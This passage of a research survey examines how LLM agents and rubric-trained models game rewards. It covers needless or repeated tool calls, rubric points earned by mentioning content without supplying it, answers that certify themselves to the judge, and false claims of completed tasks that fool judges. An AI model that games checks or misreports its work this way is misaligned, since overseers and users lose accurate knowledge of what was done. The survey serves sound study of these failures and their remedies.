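An agent may also be right to ignore the altered evidence. If a doctored page gives the wrong capital of France, a sensible agent won't believe it. The test is more informative when the agent can't already know the answer, such as today's price of a product.

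Researchers can also remove only the latest search result and keep everything the agent had found before. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) did this at 10,000 points in agents' runs, comparing the conclusions given with and without the new result. This measures what one search adds, whereas removing all the results would measure the combined value of all the searches.

### Paying agents to use what they find

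Ma and colleagues built the idea into training. In their method, also called Proof-of-Use, each piece of retrieved text has an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must declare whether the result was helpful and list the identifiers it relied on. The final reward is the average of three parts:

- **Citation.** A step earns +1 if its format is valid, the cited identifiers exist, and the agent cites something exactly when it declares the result helpful. Otherwise it earns −1.
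- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The trainer alters a result and measures the change in the probability that the agent calls it helpful. If the agent had called it helpful, the trainer replaces the cited text with something off-topic, and the reward grows as the probability falls. If the agent had called it unhelpful, the trainer inserts text that looks relevant, and the reward grows as the probability rises.
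- **Answer.** Early in training, this part mostly rewards answers that the cited text supports. As the agent improves, it shifts towards rewarding correct answers.

The citation reward can itself produce token gestures. An agent that labels every result helpful and cites the first identifier on the list earns the full +1 at every step, whether or not it reads the text.

The other two parts are meant to prevent this. If this agent gets full marks for its answer but its opinion of the evidence never changes when the trainer alters the text, it earns (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. An agent that reacts as strongly as possible to the altered text can earn 1. Citing evidence without using it therefore earns a smaller reward than using it, but the agent is still rewarded.

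The sensitivity reward has a gap too, because it measures the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its answer. An agent could learn to recognise relevant text and still answer from memory. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stop searching after judging the evidence useless, which gives some reason for concern. The inserted text also doesn't have to be true, so the reward may teach an agent to trust anything that looks relevant.

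The method did improve accuracy. All the agents in this table use a model with 7 billion parameters, and the scores are the percentages of answers that a judge accepted:

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 64.3 | 66.6 | 61.9 | 29.3 |
| DeepResearcher+ (more tools) | 61.7 | 67.4 | 58.7 | 26.5 |
| Proof-of-Use, demonstrations only | 45.5 | 41.9 | 56.0 | 12.4 |
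| Proof-of-Use, full training | 67.2 | 78.0 | 67.2 | 34.1 |

Proof-of-Use trained its agent only on questions from HotpotQA and 2Wiki, so the agent's lead on the other two sets suggests that what it learned generalizes beyond its training data. On a set of biomedical questions, adding a useless extra tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 but lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's only from 45.6 to 43.9.

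These scores measure correct answers, so they don't directly show that the agent relies more on evidence. Altering the evidence and measuring how often each agent changes its answer would give much stronger support. Proof-of-Use also began with demonstrations by GPT-5, a far stronger model. The demonstrations alone gave poor results, but they may have made the later training more effective.

### Searches set off by a cue

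An agent can learn to make useless tool calls even when nobody rewards the calls themselves. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label that looks like a web-index reference.

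They then gave the trained agent maths problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the web-index label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it), so a grader that checked only the answers would have missed nearly all of the change in behaviour.

Other cues did more harm, including an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. On GSM8K, this instruction raised the search rate from zero to 9.5%, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. An agent trained without cues scored 89.2% with or without the same instruction, so the wording of the instruction doesn't explain the drop.

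The effect appeared only for the tool the agent had learned to use well. Adding cues that suggested Python to the maths problems during training led to few needless Python calls on factual questions. The agent had improved steadily on the factual questions but barely on the maths. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model may become more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool.

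To remove the habit, the researchers asked a judge whether each call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches fell almost to zero, with no general loss of accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run of one small model with artificial cues. The experiment therefore shows that the habit can form, but not how common it is in deployed agents.

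### Tests repeated for a judge

The needless searches in Yang's experiment earned nothing by themselves, but in *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) describe repeated calls that earned credit. They trained coding agents with a reward for the final result and smaller rewards for each stage of the work. A judge decided some of the stage rewards, for example by checking whether the agent had repeatedly tried to fix a problem and test the fix.

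An agent can satisfy that judge by running the same test command several times without changing any code. The repeated runs look like new attempts, but the agent has no new fix to test.

The researchers therefore added a program that penalises repeated commands, commands that do nothing, and similar patterns. It can only subtract reward, so an agent can't gain reward by gaming it. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the penalty. Without it, repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level, and the agent solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% with it.

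The untrained model solved 44.0%, so even the agent that learned the ritual improved. An outcome score alone would have shown that improvement without revealing the ritual. The penalty nearly eliminated the listed patterns, but an agent might still find an unlisted one, such as making a trivial edit between test runs.

### Whether a success rests on what the agent found

An agent that relies on its searches raises a different concern, because it may have found the answer already written out. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use the term "success provenance" for the information a success depended on. They gave agents the same questions in three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the material the benchmark intended. In the second, they could also find a source that stated the correct answer, and in the third, one that stated a wrong answer.

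| Model | Intended material only | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The correct answer raised every score and the wrong one lowered every score, with a gap of 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points between them. The wrong answer is an important control, because a rise in both conditions could have meant that the extra source helped simply by making the agents look further. These agents clearly used what they found, so it would be a mistake to assume that most searches don't affect the answer.

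The added source also hid a difference in ability. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points on the intended material, but the lead disappeared once the correct answer was available. The experiment used 135 questions and fairly small, older models, so the size of the effect may be different for current agents.

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite fault, in which an agent answers successfully without ever seeing the necessary evidence. Agents used real websites to complete 220 tasks, and people specified in advance what an agent would have to see to justify an answer. A judge then checked the screenshots from each run.

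Google's Gemini agent appeared to complete 83.2% of the tasks. In 12.7% of all tasks it gave an answer that looked successful without seeing the required evidence, and in another 21.8% it saw the evidence but made claims that went beyond it. That left 48.6% of tasks in which the evidence on screen supported the answer.

In one example, a user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent reached only a page of loosely related search results, on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout". It then confidently reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, a statement that appeared nowhere on the screen.

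Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini runs that the judge had marked as missing evidence, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. But the method can't show that an agent relied on evidence that did appear on screen, because that would require altering the page.

### When an unused search does harm

When a question is about a settled fact and the answer is right, it largely doesn't matter whether the agent used the search. A user who wants to know when a war ended gets the same benefit whether the answer came from a web page or from memory, and the unused search wastes only a little time and money.

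The objection is weaker when the facts can change. Nam and colleagues chose tasks about things like prices and availability, which a model can't know from training. An agent that relies on last year's price may be right today but will be wrong once the price changes. The user can't detect the error because, unlike the grader, they don't have the current answer.

Ignoring a lookup is more dangerous when a write follows. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. The agents acted less often than when they had the record, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they also called the tool that should have supplied the missing record. The researchers caution that this call may have come after the action, so it doesn't prove that the agents saw the gap and ignored it. Still, a log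 showing that an agent called the right lookup tool is poor evidence that it had the information it needed to act.

Penalising every search that leaves the answer unchanged would also penalise useful checks. The judge in Yang's experiment had instructions to count double-checking as unnecessary, which makes sense for a maths problem, where a web search is unlikely to help. But if a trainer applied the same rule to an agent that books flights, the agent would lose reward for confirming a price it already believed to be right, and would learn to skip a check that occasionally catches a price change.

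## Rubric points for mentioning instead of doing

A program can detect links, test files and tool calls. But many rubric criteria concern only what an answer says, such as whether it asks a patient a certain question. The surface marker here is a mention of the subject, and the judge has to decide whether the answer does more than mention it.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example from medical advice. A patient asks how often to go for checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer notes that guidelines differ between regions, but it never asks where the patient lives or gives a schedule. The judge marks the criterion as met.

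Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. A judge gives it when it scores a criterion highly although the answer completely lacks the information or action that the criterion requires. They measure it as a share of the total score:

vacuous credit = (sum of wₖ mₖ eₖ) / P

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, mₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met, eₖ is 1 if the required content is completely absent, and P is the total credit available. The sum covers only criteria that require specific information or an action. If the location criterion is worth 3 points out of 10 and the judge makes no other such mistake, the vacuous credit is 0.3.

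An answer that supplies half of what a criterion requires has eₖ = 0, so the formula counts only the clearest cases.

### Deleting the content and keeping the points

Fan and Yoon tested how much the credit a judge gives depends on the required content by deleting that content. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, each in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the target criterion and kept the generic statements around it. The control edit removed generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then scored all the versions.

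| Judge | Awards that survived deletion of the required content | Awards that survived deletion of generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

In the control, which deleted only filler, judges still withdrew 5% to 7% of awards. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the content that was supposed to earn the point raised the withdrawal rate only 11 percentage points above the control. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was 25 points.

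The 82% figure means that GPT-4o-mini would usually have awarded the same points without the required content. It is not the share of training credit that was undeserved, because many of the original answers may have contained that content and earned their points fairly. The figure may also be somewhat too high, since GPT-5.5 could have left traces of the content behind.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a related test in which the evidence in an answer was reversed while the conversation and the rubric stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs, whereas a judge that based its verdict on the evidence would have done so every time. Ambiguous criteria and badly constructed answers may explain some of the failures, and the model is small and old.

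### What training does with undeserved points

A few wrong points in a benchmark score may not matter much. In training they can matter a great deal, because the usual algorithm works from small differences between answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

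advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.3 of the first answer's reward is vacuous credit.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward without vacuous credit | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
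| A | 0.8 | +1.39 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.6 | +0.87 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.6 | +0.87 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.99 | 0.5 | −0.87 |

The wrong award raises the group mean from 0.55 to 0.625, and training reinforces only answer A. Without the award, training should discourage A and reinforce B and C, so one misjudged criterion reverses the direction of the update for three of the four answers.

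If the judge had given all four answers the same undeserved 0.3, the mean would also have risen by 0.3 and the advantages would not have changed. But an answer that actually asked for the patient's location would have gained nothing by asking.

Fan and Yoon trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained it once with each of the two judges above. A panel of three stronger judges scored the model's responses on separate test conversations and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the panel's score fell.

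A strict panel would lower the whole curve, but strictness alone wouldn't make the curve fall while the reward rises. Vacuous credit persisted throughout both runs, but the paper doesn't show that it kept growing, so it may not account for the whole gap. Other experiments point to four ways a rubric reward can go wrong.

### The judge misreads the criterion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* isolates the judge's mistakes by having different judges grade the same answers to the same prompts with the same rubrics. Its main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B supplying the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the points those judges had awarded.

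The paper's main measure concerns only the points that the model has just learned to earn. Every 25 training steps, it takes the criteria that the training judge now credits but didn't credit at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend.

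The weak judge had looked much better before training. On the untrained model's answers, it wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. These percentages have a different denominator, which includes criteria the judge rejected. Still, they are a poor guide to what happens in training, because training pushes the model toward answers that the judge gets wrong.

GPT-5.4 helped sort 53,447 wrong awards by the reason for the mistake:

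- In 36.0%, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic.

The stent example could fall under either of the last two, since the judge may have inferred the question from the remark about regions or settled for a mention of regions. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many wrong awards as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of reasons was nearly the same, which suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

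### The rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and names Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

The answer met the criterion, so the credit isn't vacuous. The problem is the missing criterion, which a more careful judge using the same rubric wouldn't fix.

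*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this with the medical model that GPT-OSS-120B had trained. The three panel judges compared its answers with those of the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

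This may be because about 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

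The imbalance is understandable, because it is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer should contain but impossible to list every way an answer might mislead. The evidence is only correlational, since the model wasn't retrained on a more balanced rubric.

### Easy points make up for a missing essential

Most rubric rewards add up the points. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for telling a patient to seek emergency care and 1 point for each of six pieces of general advice. An answer that gives all the general advice but omits the emergency referral scores 6 out of 10, while an answer that gives only the referral scores 4.

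*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this addition causes much of the harm. It scores medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of score that training optimizes. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or lost in a long text.

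Ordinary rubric training of Qwen3-4B raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another answer, the advice to call 911 appeared only after 2,165 characters.

The incentive was already there before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

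| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Naming an item raised the reward far more than deleting the most important advice lowered it. Only the gain from naming stands out from the noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point. The judge in this study rewarded a specific name without any supporting content, but not a vague mention of the topic.

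To test whether adding up points caused the problem, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. One version grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. Another gave the judge the whole list and asked for a single overall score. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

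| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone wasn't the cause. Changing only the way the reward combined the criteria recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost. This is good evidence that adding up points does harm, but most of the loss remained.

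The paper attributes the remainder mainly to points still being added across groups. ProRubric's answers ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, because a longer answer could still earn points from more groups. Another explanation, equally natural and compatible with the first, is that few criteria penalize irrelevant material.

The damage also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

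### Answers written for the grader

A model can also earn points by writing about its answer instead of giving one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, list five shortcuts of this kind:

- **Addressing the evaluator.** The answer mentions the rubric, the criteria or the score.
- **Certifying itself.** The answer asserts that it is correct, complete or long enough.
- **Announcing content.** The answer lists what it should derive or discuss but never supplies it.
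- **Copying the criterion.** The answer repeats the criterion's keywords without the explanation or calculation that the criterion requires.
- **Padding.** The answer repeats text so that it seems to cover more.

One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The model described the order in which the derivation appeared, said the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it a perfect score. Another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

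The model with the perfect score had first learned to imitate answers by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning from that starting point, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claims of this kind. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time ignoring such claims and quoting the text that met each criterion. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

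Nearly all of that fall came from the new instructions. A program that checked the quotations lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404. Qwen3-32B could therefore often detect missing content when the prompt told it to check for it, so the original prompt was partly at fault.

The original scores had also stopped being useful for training in 41.2% of groups, where all eight answers had a perfect rubric score. Each score equaled the group mean, so the rubric gave GRPO no signal to separate the answers.

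Wang and colleagues compared this model with one trained by a different first stage, in which the student wrote its own answers and the larger model supplied probabilities for each next word. The search flagged only 1.7% of that model's answers, and its average score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 after regrading. This small change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge regraded only flagged answers, so answers with shortcuts that the keywords missed kept their original scores.

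The problem also appeared in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, where the model learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and discuss performance, but did neither. The judge gave it 30 out of 30 points. Judges that grade agents can make a similar mistake when they rely on the agent's closing message.

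### What the remedies gain

Fan and Yoon's remedy for vacuous credit is to ask the judge for three scores on each criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage whether the required content is there at all, and support whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The reward uses the lowest of the three:

criterion score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

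If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the criterion scores zero. An average would still have given partial credit for a missing question. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because an answer can include a sample size that is wrong.

Using one judge for all three scores is the weak point, because a judge that mistakes a remark about regions for a question about location may make the same mistake under "coverage". Fan and Yoon therefore added a reward that doesn't depend on the judge. A small reader model receives only the answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain.

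Their full method, which also revises the rubric during training, raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. But other variants of GRPO achieved most of that gain without addressing vacuous credit, and the full method beat the best of them by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 2.59 on a dental benchmark. Each result comes from a single training run. The paper also doesn't repeat the deletion test with the new rule, which would have shown directly whether the awards now depend on the content.

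Grouping criteria, as ProRubric does, had a larger measured effect, though on a different scale. It can also give good partial work too low a score. In the earlier ten-point example, suppose the emergency referral and three pieces of advice form a seven-point group, scored all or nothing. The answer without the referral scores 3 instead of 6, as intended, but the answer with only the referral scores 0 instead of 4. A version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit within each group did about as well as the strict one (36.3 against 36.8), so a developer may not need the all-or-nothing rule.

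In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria unchanged but leave a random 30% to 50% of them out of the reward at each training step, so no single trick raises the reward every time. All answers in a group are scored on the same subset, which keeps their rewards comparable.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout drops similar criteria as a unit, which raises that chance to 50%.

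The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. In the ordinary science run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% late in training. With half the criteria dropped, it averaged 57.4% late in training. The largest gain on the hard part of HealthBench was 3.0 points, and one of the smallest model's runs gained nothing.

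Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have produced a model ten points better than the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires an independent measure of quality, such as occasional grading by the expensive judge.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This gap in probability narrows as the model learns to produce such answers unaided. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show that the panel's score had peaked.

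Dropout and early stopping don't add missing criteria to a rubric. Rubric Armor tries to find them before training by repeating a cycle in which one model writes an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious defect, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it.

On nine sets of answer pairs, the better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time under the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% under the initial rubrics and 74.0% under the best rival method. Most of the gain depended on having the attacking model write the bad answer, because accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible defects. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from adding more criteria. But the repairs only cover defects that a model detects.

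*Eat Your Precision* (2026) tries to discourage padding. Its reward combines rubric coverage with precision, the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct. Unneeded material therefore lowers the reward even if no criterion forbids it.

| Remedy | Measure | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule and other evidence checks | Accuracy score, hard part of HealthBench | 11.8 | 13.0 |
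| ProRubric's groups | Appropriateness of medical answers | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Dropping half the criteria | Stronger judge's late score, science | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Stronger training judge | Exploitation rate late in training, medicine | 65% | 15–21% |
| Attacking and repairing the rubric | Correct ranking of answer pairs | 70.1% | 77.1% |

The remedies can't be ranked by these gains because the measures differ too much. Using a stronger judge reduced undeserved credit most clearly, but the model trained with that judge still lost to the untrained model when the panel judged without a rubric.

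### How reliably judges check a criterion

How much a stronger judge can help depends on how accurate the best judges are. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 cases has a research report or a coding agent's trajectory, one criterion, and a human label for whether the work meets that criterion. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers then settled the disagreements.

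The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which averages how often the judge passes criteria that the work meets and how often it fails criteria that the work doesn't meet. A judge that passes everything therefore scores 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |

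The best judges are about as accurate as the human annotators, but their mistakes still add up over a long rubric. With 22 criteria, the median in *sudo L7*, a judge that is wrong 10.6% of the time makes more than two mistakes per run on average.

Judges commonly accepted partial evidence as enough to meet a whole requirement. For example, one criterion required an assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a secret key but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed it because it had kept the key secret. Judges also made the opposite error of adding demands that weren't in the criterion.

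Telling a judge to be strict helps some models and hurts others. On coding trajectories, a prompt that required rubric points to be explicitly and completely satisfied raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Taking a majority of three to five votes from the same judge helped, but further votes added little because they repeat the judge's consistent errors. Different models might correct each other better, since the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average.

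Two features of the benchmark probably make judges look more reliable than they are in training. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and criteria that combined several conditions, but combined conditions accounted for 36% of the wrong awards in the exploitation study. The main scores also come from judges that checked one criterion at a time. When a call covered four or five criteria on a coding trajectory, every judge tested lost accuracy, often by more than ten points. *Rubric Dropout* and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had the judge grade the entire rubric in a single call during training to save money.

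## Completion reports taken as proof of completion

An agent usually ends its run with a message about what it has done. A sentence such as "Your refund has been processed" is a surface marker of finished work, and no marker is easier to produce. A worthless test still has to run and a bad citation still needs an address, but a completion claim takes only a few words and can cover every requirement of the task at once.

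Unlike a program that compares databases, a judge that reads the trajectory also sees the agent's closing message. The tool calls and their results are long and need interpreting, while the message is short and reports that the task is complete, which is what the judge has to determine. If the judge relies on the message, the agent's own claim in effect decides the grade.

When an agent claims to have completed a task but the recorded state shows that it hasn't, the claim is a false success. A judge that passes the run because of that claim gives token credit, much as it gives vacuous credit when it accepts a mention of the required content in place of the content itself.

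### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench by eight models and 1,879 runs of AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping.

The tau2-bench program had marked 1,730 of its runs as failures. Advani sorted these by their closing message, using one list of phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and another of admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counted as a false success if its message matched only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

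The lists are crude, since "has been" also matches "your request has been denied". But human labels based on the full trajectory agreed with the lists on 91.5% of 200 sampled runs.

| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check whether a repair worked, so a false claim is harder to sustain. That may explain the low figure, but the figure comes from one set of tasks with only 15 false successes, and those tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

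The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these runs it tended to give reasons why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

AppWorld needs no phrase lists, because the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field and a program separately tests the result. Advani used only the two agent designs that ever write "fail" and left out their 1,042 runs that stopped without a report. If all of those runs failed, counting them would lower the share of false successes from 76% to 49%.

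In the paper's totals, agents built on the two designs wrote "success" in the field 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. All 454 reports of "fail" were true. These agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models from the same period, so the 71% figure is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

### How judges handled the claims

Advani then gave five judges a sample of tau2-bench runs under five prompts. The judges saw the full run, the run without its closing message, the run with a checklist, only the customer's requests and the tool records, or the full run with an instruction to review it turn by turn.

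The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Judge | Full run | Closing message removed | All agent messages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
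| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions, and the best result was 0.632.

Advani's explanation is that judges anchor on confident wording. Among runs that had all failed, the judges rated those ending in an admission of failure as much more likely to have failed than those ending in a claim of success. By itself this is weak evidence of anchoring, because an admission of failure is a good reason to conclude that a run failed.

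In a small but more direct test, GPT-4o took runs that had failed and honestly reported it, and rewrote only their closing messages as confident claims. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs, about a quarter, because of the wording alone.

Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, though only a little, so confident wording was probably not the main problem. Even with all the agent's messages removed, the judges were still close to guessing. They seem to have had as much trouble telling from the tool records whether the task was done as they had resisting the agent's claim that it was.

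On AppWorld the judges saw only the list of calls, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani suggests that the judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of completed work, but the evidence for this is indirect. The comparison is also a poor test, because it measures whether a judge can tell false successes from honest failures, and all of these runs had failed. A perfect judge would say that no agent had completed its task, and would score 0.5.

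### Counting words instead

Advani also trained simple detectors that count words and word pairs, with extra weight for rare ones. On tau2-bench tasks not seen in training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On AppWorld, counting call names gave 0.95.

The AppWorld score has the same problem as the judges' score. It measures how well the detector separates false successes from honest failures, which the agent's own status field already does perfectly, but a user needs to know which claims of success are true.

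The tau2-bench result is more useful. If people can review only 10% of runs, the detector's picks include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's picks. Half of the detector's picks are false alarms.

Because the labels came from the wording of the closing message, a detector that reads the message may partly be relearning the phrase lists. Advani tested this by removing the message from the full trajectory, and the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924. But on tau2-bench, scores that high occurred only when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, so the detector may have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

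Such a detector probably wouldn't stay reliable for long if it were used in training. Its score depends on the agent's phrasing, not the refund records, so an agent rewarded for avoiding detection could change its phrasing and still not issue the refund. Nobody has trained an agent against this detector, but the rewriting test is discouraging. All 50 rewritten runs were false successes, and the detector scored only 10 of them above 0.5.

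Wording also changes without such pressure. A detector trained on runs from 2024 models scored at most 0.73 on runs from newer models, and one trained on airline tasks fell to about 0.7 on retail tasks. Advani recommends using these detectors only to choose which runs people should check.

The judges in this comparison are now old, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The best judges in RuVerBench, which are newer, were about as accurate as people on single criteria. Checking one criterion is easier than judging a whole run, but current judges could probably score higher than the ones here.

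### Rewriting the judge's instructions

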